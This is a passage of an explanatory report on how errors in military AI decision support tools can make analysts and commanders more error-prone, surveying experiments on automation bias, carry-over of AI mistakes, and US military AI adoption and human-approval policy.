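# How AI errors can make military decision-makers more error-prone

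## What the claim says and where commanders meet AI advice

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, nominate targets and draft assessments. Much of the software they use for this consists of AI decision support systems, which analyse data and give a person a finding, forecast or recommendation but leave the decision to that person. These systems make mistakes, and armed forces count on users to catch them.

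In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who rely on such software check it less and may lose the ability to make complex assessments on their own. Michael Hay, a research psychologist who works on leadership for the US Army, makes a similar case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. If they are right, relying on AI can make the people who are supposed to catch its errors worse at catching them.

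### Three versions of the claim

People who make this claim can mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one meaning may not support another. In a hypothetical case, an image-recognition tool mislabels fuel trucks as missile launchers when the sun is low.

In its narrowest version, the claim is that wrong AI advice worsens the decision it concerns. For example, an analyst who would have recognised a fuel truck unaided accepts the AI's wrong label, and the truck goes on a target list. An experimenter can test this version by comparing people who received wrong advice with people who received none.

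A stronger version of the claim is that people keep making the AI's mistake after the advice stops. If the network failed a month later and the analyst had to sort the images by eye, she would still mistake fuel trucks for launchers at dusk because she picked up the habit from the tool. This is carry-over, which some papers call inherited bias. Testing for it takes more work because the experimenter has to take the AI away and then check whether people still make the same mistake.

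The broadest version of the claim is that AI errors can worsen people's judgement in general, even when nobody copies a particular mistake. One route is misplaced trust. An analyst who has watched the tool do well for months may stop opening the images, or one who has watched it fail badly may ignore it when it is right. The other route is skill loss, in which people get worse at working unaided because the AI has taken over the tasks that kept them in practice. Skill loss fits the claim a little awkwardly, because a tool that never erred could cause it too, but it matters here because it leaves people less able to catch the AI's errors.

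Commanders may still do better with AI than without it. Suppose the analyst labels 80 vehicles in 100 correctly when working alone, and the tool labels 90 correctly. If her errors are unrelated to the tool's, she would have correctly labelled about eight of the ten vehicles it gets wrong. If she always follows the tool, she gets all ten wrong but still finishes with 90 correct instead of 80. So the narrow version can hold even for a tool that improves results overall. Carry-over and declining judgement do further harm that the score of 90 doesn't measure, because they make her perform worse when the tool is off, or when conditions change and it errs far more often.

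### From a sensor to an approved strike

How easily a person can catch an error depends partly on what the software is doing. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews a largely American set of products and sorts their tasks into three groups. Situational awareness includes mapping enemy forces and spotting unusual ship movements. Planning and execution includes pairing a target with a weapon and generating candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. Prediction ranges from forecasting when equipment will need repair to giving early warning that a country is preparing for war. Many products do tasks from more than one group.

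Analysts cannot check a forecast of what an enemy will do next week the way they can check a label against a photograph. Probasco and colleagues therefore ask for extra scrutiny of predictions unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, as predictions of a ballistic missile's impact point do. They point out that even the weather is reliably predictable only about a week ahead, although people have observed it for far longer and measured it far better than they have wars.

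Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined targeting case that shows where people enter the process. The software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and civilians' social media posts about nearby military movements. It gives an analyst a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to the surroundings. The analyst is usually the person in the chain closest to the raw material and best placed to recheck the image or transcript. The analyst decides whether the finding is sound enough to pass on, and in this case also asks the software for ways to strike the target.

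A staff officer comes next and prepares decisions for a commander. The officer typically sees a target with its location, a short written justification and a few options that match an aircraft or launcher with a munition, and decides which of them to put forward. In the memo's case, new intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move. The software produces a revised plan using forces already in the area, but their munition has a larger blast radius. The staff must now decide whether to accept more risk to civilians or let the target escape.

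The commander sees a briefing with the preferred option, the estimate of civilian harm, and a military lawyer's advice on whether the strike is lawful. The commander then judges whether the target is worth striking now, given everything else in the operation, and can often give the final approval. If the expected civilian harm or the political stakes exceed what headquarters has delegated, the request goes to a higher authority. That person generally sees the shortest summary of all, with the agreement of everyone below already attached, and answers yes or no. Practice varies between forces, and when time is short one person may fill two of these roles.

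An analyst might also ask a chatbot to summarise a batch of captured orders, then put the summary in an intelligence report that others read without seeing the orders. Errors in such reports can affect decisions about military action. A flawed report prepared with AI help nearly led US forces to board a Chinese vessel in 2026, according to the CNN account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

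Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that, in this sequence, the software determines the options before anyone starts choosing. A commander who picks carefully among three options still cannot pick a fourth that the software failed to generate, unless someone on the staff thinks of it.

### Terms for good and bad reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's advice, or to not act when it gives none, without enough checking. Hay calls it "accept-and-forget" thinking, in which a leader assumes the machine has already vetted the answer and moves on. A targeting officer who approves a target list because the confidence scores are high, without opening a single image, shows automation bias even if every target turns out to be correct.

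When the machine is wrong, the bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when an artillery battery fires at a supposed launcher while a drone feed on the next screen shows a fuel truck. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a ship's watch officer might dismiss a strange radar contact because the threat software has raised no alert. Hay also counts as omission errors cases where leaders are so swamped with data that they cannot decide without a recommendation. That is a real problem, but it is closer to paralysis than to misplaced trust, and the narrower meaning is more useful for sorting evidence.

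Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, the tendency to reject a machine's advice after seeing it err, even where it is more accurate than the person. An intelligence cell might see its ship-tracking tool mistake a trawler for a patrol boat, then identify ships by hand for the rest of the deployment and make more mistakes than the tool would have. Hay compares this to soldiers losing trust in the M16 rifle after it jammed in Vietnam. Those soldiers had good reason for their distrust, whereas in algorithm aversion the distrust itself makes results worse.

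Calibrated reliance lies between these failings. It means following advice where it is likely to be right and rejecting it where it is likely to be wrong. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives a naval example. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual also instructs them to monitor the launch closely.

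The catapult is an easy case, though. The computer controls the aircraft instead of advising the pilot, the task is nearly the same each time, and everyone learns within seconds whether it worked. An officer with a target list may wait weeks to learn whether an entry was correct, or may never find out, and so has much less feedback for judging how much to trust the AI.

It is unclear how often officers at war fall into any of these patterns. Hay, who is plainly worried about automation bias, concedes that nobody yet fully knows how it will appear in Army units under the stress of combat. He argues that the Army cannot assume civilian findings will transfer, and wants it to run its own experiments, including fatigue and time pressure, at its combat training centres.

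### How many people use these systems

The clearest figures on military AI use come from the United States. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, opened in December 2025 and gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, said over 1.6 million people had used the platform within six months. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary at the department, put the figure at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel and said that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day". *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports these remarks and Mazol's estimate that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

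Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher number from another senior official. A platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total, so either the officials counted users differently or one figure was out of date. By either figure, more than half the workforce has tried the platform.

These totals overstate how many people receive AI advice about combat. The department introduced GenAI.mil to help with back-office functions and other tasks, and a clerk who uses it to tidy a travel form counts as a user. The plan to extend the models to the secret and top-secret networks, which Harper also reports, is more telling because staff there handle classified intelligence and plans.

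The Maven Smart System is much closer to the use of force. Built by the American data company Palantir, it grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that dates back about a decade. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data, and runs object detection on the images. Its user base grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to Mazol, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, took place between those dates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This figure is a count of strikes and does not show the error rate, how long anyone spent checking each target, or what part AI played in any one attack, such as the strike at Minab.

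Maven is also spreading to lower levels of command and replacing older tools. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October that the Marine Corps had told its organisations at every echelon to give authorised personnel their own accounts. By then Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to the AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A single system is easier to learn and to keep supplied with data, but it also removes some of the occasions on which two systems would have disagreed and prompted someone to look again.

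The public record is thinner for other countries. Israeli forces have used Habsora ("the Gospel"), which Hay describes as rapidly generating target lists and marking the expected collateral damage with colour codes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point to expanding use of AI in Ukraine. Outside the active wars, Probasco and colleagues mostly collected statements of intent. China's People's Liberation Army has asked developers for software to support decisions by battalion and company commanders. Japan has set 2027 as a target for using AI to speed up decisions. A Russian statement anticipates "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" in political and military decisions, while according to an Australian one, high-level strategic advice was beyond the AI of 2020. These statements show that interest is wide, but they are poor evidence of what officers in those forces use today.

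### Why rules on human approval depend on the answer

Many proposals for governing military AI rely on a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before anyone, or any machine, takes it. Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the phrase creates a false sense of security, because placing a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. Diplomats have at least noticed the problem, and Kahn notes that both the draft text of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy mention automation bias.

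US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Kahn reads this as covering the full range of military AI. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, leaves out software that only makes recommendations. They attribute the lack of scrutiny of such software to an assumption that it preserves human judgement because a human still makes the decision.

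The invented image tool mislabels ten vehicles in every 100. A rule-maker who presumes that the approver checks as well as an unaided analyst will expect the approver to catch about eight of those mistakes and miss two. If trust in the tool means that the approver catches only two, eight get through, four times as many, each with a human approval on file. The approver may also have a career reason to say yes. Hay observes that a commander who follows intuition and errs can look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say that he used the most advanced tool available.

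The proposed remedies differ in how much they rely on human approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support, make a named individual accountable for each engagement, and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. That review depends on operators' attention, which their memo's account of automation bias says will fade, although they also ask for training and for logs that others can audit. Kahn is sceptical of mandatory human control, which can add to the load on people already under stress, and puts more faith in testing, doctrine and rigorous training, over which armed forces have unusual control. Kahn's approach works only if training changes how people treat a machine's advice when they are tired and short of time.

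## How a wrong recommendation worsens the decision at hand

The training Kahn has in mind would have to overcome a habit that experimenters can produce in minutes. When people get a hard question and a confident wrong answer from a machine, many do worse than people who get no help. Researchers have tested this narrow version of the claim mostly on nurses, radiologists, students and online volunteers, and only occasionally on soldiers or sailors.

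### How advice displaces a judgement

Wrong advice can cause errors at several points between looking at a picture and deciding what is in it. In the example of the fuel truck at dusk, the image tool might first draw a box around one vehicle in a wide frame. The box directs the analyst's attention to that vehicle and away from everything else.

The US Navy uses similar cues to help operators search sonar scans of the sea floor for threats. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger called satisfaction of search, in which an operator who has found the marked object stops looking or assumes that the software has marked everything there is to find. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and an operator can go through a whole sea-floor dataset without coming across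 one.

In one experiment, 36 active-duty personnel trained in this work searched simulated scans while staying awake for more than 24 hours. The cues they received included false alarms and misses. Their detection accuracy with the cues held steady as they tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters because commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate. It is hard to tell how much the cues contributed to the steady accuracy, because the only session without them took place while everyone was fresh.

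The analyst then starts from the label on the box. She asks whether the vehicle could be a launcher rather than what it is, and at dusk a fuel truck could look like one. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

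These figures include no unaided readings, so some of that gap may come from right suggestions helping. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced specialists got more than half the cases wrong, even though they read this kind of image for a living. Experience alone probably won't protect a seasoned image analyst from wrong suggestions.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants for an answer before giving them any advice, to see whether they would then change it. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

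When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment and 67.3% in an online one. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and the experimenters had reminded them that errors could kill children. People were less likely to reverse answers they felt surer of, and less likely to reverse a civilian identification than an enemy one.

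Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military threat detection. Participants saw each image for about two-thirds of a second, so they had little evidence to weigh against the robot's opinion, whereas an analyst can usually reopen the file. But nobody told the participants whether they had been right, and officers with a target list often don't find out either.

Advice seems to discourage people from rechecking the evidence. Clinicians tend to stop looking for confirming evidence once they have a machine's verdict, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. The military equivalent would be a watch officer whose display shows no threat. In a study of real diagnoses cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect finding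 of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) measured whether people checked software's advice in a simulated command task. A hundred young adults had ten seconds per trial to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and an artillery unit to engage it. Software recommended a pairing, and participants could click once to see the distances needed to check it. Almost no participants did so during a block of trials in which the advice was always right.

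In later blocks the advice was right 80% of the time. The researchers had chosen participants by gene variant to form two groups of 50. When the advice was wrong, one group checked it more than twice as often as the other and made the correct decision more often (86.5% of trials against 75.4%). The genetic finding needs replication, as the researchers acknowledge. Armed forces can make more use of the finding that the group that checked more also caught more errors, even with a ten-second time limit.

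Checking doesn't always catch the error, though. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open enough information to show that the advice is wrong but follow it anyway. So even if a log shows that the analyst opened the image, she may not have noticed the fuel truck.

Finally, advice raises confidence. Doubt would normally send the analyst back to the image, or lead her to report that she cannot identify the vehicle. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, and let them decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% with it. When advice appeared automatically,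 as it does on a targeting screen, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

In one of the experiments, correct answers fell from 28% to 10% when AI was available, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer and deducting ten for each wrong one made them ask for advice less often and raised their accuracy with AI to 17%, still well below the 33% for people with the same incentive but no AI. Officers have far more at stake than the participants did, and more relevant knowledge than most people have of film costumes, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

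In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot whose accuracy the experimenters secretly controlled. Access to the chatbot made people more confident even though it was wrong about half the time, according to *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from Wharton, the researchers' business school. People overrode wrong answers far more often when they were rewarded for accuracy and given immediate feedback. A commander can give people a reason to be careful but often cannot provide that feedback.

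### Nurses with misleading predictions

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, examined how AI predictions ranging from good to bad affect people in or entering a profession. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The researchers used a Joint Activity Test, their method for measuring people and AI together.

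Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest. Every case came with a chart of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. The display took four forms:

- the chart with no AI help
- the chart with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
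- the chart with AI annotations highlighting relevant data
- the chart with both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants performed 53 to 67% better when AI predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A fall can exceed 100% because the percentages compare the change in concern with the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies when they had no AI. They don't measure the share of correct answers. Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern for emergency patients at 7 on average and for other patients at 4, a gap of three points. If a falsely reassuring prediction lowers concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 4, the fall equals the whole gap, or 100%, and the nurse is no more worried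 about that patient than about a stable one. A 120% fall would lower the rating to 3.4, below the average for stable patients.

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Performance collapsed even when the data displayed beside a wrong prediction did not support it, so showing users supporting data may not be enough for them to catch a bad recommendation. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A target nomination that lists its sources beside a prominent confidence score could have the same weakness.

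The wrong predictions also led to errors on cases that nurses handled easily on their own but the algorithm struggled with. Nurses should have been able to make up for the algorithm's weakness on these cases, but participants given misleading predictions mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the participants were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the machine. If so, telling people to try harder won't help much.

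Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would perform, and military analysts have different training and face different pressures. The main performance losses reported also come from the most misleading predictions, so they describe a bad case rather than the typical error. The screen layout, with a single bold score beside evidence that takes effort to read, seems most likely to carry over to military settings.

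### When the gains outweigh the losses

A simple model gives the point at which a tool's help outweighs its harm. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *g* the gain in a person's accuracy when its advice is correct, and *d* the drop when its advice is wrong. Then:

average change in accuracy = *a·g* − (1 − *a*)·*d*

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point, *a* = *d*/(*g* + *d*). Below it, people would do better without the tool.

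Suppose an analyst is right 85% of the time unaided. Correct advice raises her accuracy to 95%, so *g* is 0.10, and wrong advice lowers it to 45%, so *d* is 0.40. The break-even point is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the average change is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.05, which raises her overall accuracy to 90%. But in the 10% of cases where the AI is wrong, her accuracy falls from 85% to 45%.

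Skilled people have more to lose from wrong recommendations. Somebody who is right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 percentage points of accuracy from good advice but can lose as many as 85 from bad advice. A person who always follows the tool benefits only if it is more accurate than she is on her own.

Some experiments have measured *g* and *d*. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. Subtracting the paper's published differences gives the effect of advice in the last row.

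| Source of the values | Gain when advice is right | Loss when advice is wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 points | 40 points | 80% |
| Shaw and Nave, reasoning puzzles | 25 points | 15 points | 38% |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, the group that checked less | 8.1 points | 7.1 points | 47% |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 5.5 points | 5.3 points | 49% |

AI advice looks much better in these results than in the worked example. The AI in the pooled datasets was right 77% of the time, well above break-even, and its advice raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average. If anything, people were reluctant to change their answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. That last figure is evidence against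 the view that people accept whatever a machine suggests, although the order in which people see advice and form their own view may partly explain it.

Parasuraman and colleagues probably understate how much wrong advice lowered scores in their command task, because everyone did the unaided block first and had more practice by the time they received wrong advice. The group that checked more scored higher with wrong advice (86.5%) than unaided (83.9%), more likely because of practice than because the advice helped.

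Other results are closer to the worked example, or worse. In the mammography experiment, readers were 37 to 60 points more accurate with right suggestions than with wrong ones, depending on experience, compared with 50 points in the worked example. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy while correct ones brought no significant improvement. If *g* really is close to zero, the break-even point is close to 100%. Officers may do better than students. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found that West Point cadets were better calibrated than civilians when they took advice on identifying targets. Nobody has yet published measurements of *g* and *d* for a fielded targeting tool.

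The worked example also assumes that the analyst's unaided accuracy is 85% whether the AI is right or wrong. That is often false, because some cases, such as blurred images, are hard for both people and AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and students diagnosing ear infections were already less accurate on the images with wrong AI diagnoses before seeing any advice. If the analyst would have been right on only 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong, wrong advice lowers her accuracy on those cases by 15 points instead of 40. With her overall accuracies unchanged, the break-even point falls to about 68%.

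In the nursing study, by contrast, the algorithm failed on some cases that nurses found easy, so using their average unaided accuracy as the baseline would understate the damage. To find out whether its own tool fails on cases that analysts find easy or hard, an armed force has to test its analysts on those cases without the tool.

A more accurate tool can also increase *d*. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera report that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade raises the AI from 90% to 95% right, and the analyst, now more trusting, loses 60 points instead of 40 when the AI is wrong. Her overall accuracy improves slightly, to 91.5%, but she is right only a quarter of the time when the AI is wrong.

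### When an average is the wrong measure

The tool in the worked example still reduces errors overall. Over 1,000 vehicles, the unaided analyst makes 150 errors. With the tool she makes 100, because correct advice prevents 90 errors and wrong advice adds 40. An army that rejected the tool would therefore make 50 more errors, some of which would also kill people. If every error does equal harm and the errors are scattered, the average is the right measure, even when the decision is lethal.

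In much military work, such as sorting maintenance reports or predicting which trucks need repair, an error by the software usually wastes some time and money, and someone can correct it.

In decisions about the use of force, the errors that the tool prevents may be quite different from the ones it adds. Suppose it prevents 90 errors, mostly missed launchers, and adds 40, mostly civilian trucks wrongly identified as targets. The accuracy figure counts all these errors equally, but the tool does net harm if an added error is more than 2.25 times as bad as a prevented one. People will disagree about how to weigh a strike on civilians against a launcher that escapes and may fire on a city.

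The errors may also cluster. If the tool fails when the sun is low, its 100 wrong labels among 1,000 vehicles will be concentrated in a few evenings, when the analyst's accuracy drops towards 45% while everyone around her still thinks the tool is 90% accurate. An enemy who discovers the weakness can make such evenings more common by moving vehicles at dusk, so the tool may give correct advice less often in a war than it did in testing. The nursing researchers similarly complain that safety evaluations hide rare but severe failures behind average gains.

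The law of war also applies to each attack separately. Those who plan or decide on a strike must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, even if the tool has a good record on the previous 900 targets. An officer who knows only the tool's average accuracy cannot tell whether a quick look is enough. It may be enough at noon, but at dusk the officer would need to know that the tool tends to fail in low sun, and would need time to open the image or ask for another source.

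## How people repeat an AI's mistakes after it is switched off

In the second version of the claim, carry-over, people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. An officer who knows that the image tool fails in low sun can have the analyst work without it in the evenings. That gets rid of the tool's wrong labels, but if she has learned from it to mistake fuel trucks for launchers at dusk, she will keep putting the trucks on the target list, and the software's logs won't show why.

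### Wrong labels on tissue samples

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an invented disease to study whether people repeat an AI's mistakes after it is switched off. Participants looked at squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples, and decided whether each patient was ill. Half the participants were told that more dark cells than light meant illness, and the other half were told the reverse. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded people who still could not apply the rule after a second attempt.

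The main task had 60 samples. In the AI group, a coloured label above each sample showed the fictitious AI's answer, "positive" or "negative". The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light. Those ten were harder than the rest, but people working alone rarely got them wrong. None of them appeared among the first ten samples, so participants had time to build some trust in the AI.

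In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. This is another example of the narrow version of the claim, in a task that people could do almost perfectly by themselves.

The second experiment also tested whether the errors carried over. 199 online volunteers classified the same 60 samples, then 25 more with no AI. While the AI was on, its users misjudged 35% of the affected samples, compared with 6% for the group without it. Once it was off, their error rate fell to 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. So a little under half of the extra errors remained after the wrong labels were gone.

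The habit also spread to samples that the AI had never labelled. Five of the 25 samples were split evenly between dark and light, so they had no right answer. On average, former AI users put 2.91 of the five in the category that the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.15 for people who had not used it. The difference is small but worrying for an analyst, who will often face ambiguous images.

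In the third experiment, 197 volunteers classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Half started with the AI and half without. On-screen messages told them whether the AI was on. People who started with the AI misjudged 37% of the affected samples while it was on and 33% after it was switched off. The fall was not statistically significant, though this does not prove that the error rate stayed the same. Still, after the AI was switched off, these people did nearly as badly as those who were receiving its wrong labels.

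Contrary to what Vicente and Matute had expected, people who worked alone first did not resist the bad advice. Their error rate rose from 7% unaided to 37% when the AI came on. This weakens the hope that officers who learned the job before AI arrived will be safe, although practice on 40 samples is hardly comparable to a career. The experiment ended for this group after the phase with AI, so it cannot show whether earlier practice would have helped them recover after losing the AI.

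In the second experiment, 58% of participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and in the third, 81% did. Noticing that a tool is sometimes wrong evidently does not stop people from adopting its mistakes.

One objection to experiments like these is that people naturally do worse when they lose a useful tool, as an accountant does without a spreadsheet. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, warn against treating such a drop as proof that the tool has changed the person. They argue that the proper comparison is with someone who had a different history. The second experiment makes that comparison, and its AI users ended up doing worse than people who had never had the AI.

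### Later tests of the same effect

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the experiment with 86 medical students, who might have been expected to take a diagnosis more seriously. After the AI was switched off, the students who had used it misjudged 26% of the affected samples, compared with 1% for the control group. They also put 76% of the evenly split samples in the category the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 39% for the control group.

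Vicente and Matute (2026) mainly tested warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, but one of their experiments included people who never used the AI. That experiment again found that users who had received no warning repeated the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. Users who had been warned did so less.

| Experiment | People compared | Unaided errors after using the AI | Unaided errors without earlier AI use |
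|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute (2023), second experiment | 199 online volunteers | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute (2023), third experiment | 197 online volunteers | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues (2025) | 86 medical students | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute (2026), third experiment, no warning | 162 online volunteers | 24% | 6% |

The effect is clearly repeatable with this task. How far it extends to other tasks is less clear, since all four experiments use the same kind of tissue sample and Vicente worked on every one. The statistics for the medical students also make the result look more certain than it is, because they pool the answers and treat each as independent, although every student gave several.

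People varied widely around these averages. In the third experiment of 2023, the standard deviation of the unaided error rate was larger than the average rate, so some participants must have copied the AI heavily while others copied it little or not at all. In most of the experiments, people who rated the AI as more helpful made more of its errors, but not in this one, so helpfulness ratings would be a poor way to identify the analysts most at risk.

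In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues asked 782 people for their first impressions of strangers' faces. Participants' choices became more stereotyped when they received recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, and the bias reversed when the recommendations contradicted those stereotypes. But the recommendations continued until the end of the experiment, so the study is better evidence of how wrong advice affects people than of whether the effect lasts after the advice stops.

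### What people pick up from the labels

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for why people in their 2023 study kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. People who had been relying on labels may have needed time to get back to looking carefully, in which case their errors should have faded as they warmed up. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The researchers point out that errors in their third experiment did not clearly fall, and that the bias spread to evenly split samples. Both findings fit the second explanation better.

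The design makes one new rule especially easy to learn. For participants who were told that more dark cells meant positive, the AI labelled every sample with at least 40% dark cells positive and every sample with 30% or fewer negative. All 60 labels, right and wrong, therefore fit a single rule with a cut-off at about 35% dark cells instead of 50%. Somebody who shifts towards that cut-off will misjudge the 40% samples, call the evenly split ones positive and judge the rest correctly.

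Some smaller differences in these papers also fit the idea that using the AI shifted people's cut-off. In the 2023 paper's third experiment, people who no longer had the AI's help misjudged 5% of the samples with 30% dark cells, which the AI had always labelled correctly. People who had not yet used it misjudged almost none. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiment, the AI instead erred on samples with 60% dark cells. Afterwards, its users misjudged 6% of the samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 13% in the control group, as would happen if their cut-off had moved away from those samples. These differences are small, and the researchers did not set out to test them, so they are only suggestive.

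If this reading is right, the analyst can still tell a truck from a launcher, but she needs less evidence than before to call something a launcher. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. They compared software that recommends an answer with software organised around hypotheses. Even when performance was identical, recommendations lowered how much evidence people treated as sufficient and changed which errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. The study is better evidence of what people learn from recommendations than of how long they retain it.

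A shifted cut-off might be easier to correct than a lost ability, for example by showing the analyst a set of confirmed trucks and launchers. But it is also unusually simple to learn. The tool in the fuel-truck example makes a more complicated mistake, because it gets one kind of vehicle wrong and only in a certain light. The tissue samples varied in only one respect, so they cannot show whether people would pick up a mistake that depends on two.

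### Faces, and the drift in people's own answers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a similar drift in a task with no written rule to consult. Its experiments involved 1,401 people in all. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

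The researchers first had 50 people judge the sets of faces alone, and these people called 53% of them "more sad". The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it called 65% "more sad". The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When it could not predict an answer from the faces, it could improve its score by leaning towards the slightly more common answer.

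A new group of 50 people started with 150 trials without the AI and called 49.9% of the sets "more sad". A small bias in the first few dozen trials disappeared as they went on. They then did 300 trials with the AI. On each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. When the AI disagreed, they switched about a third of the time.

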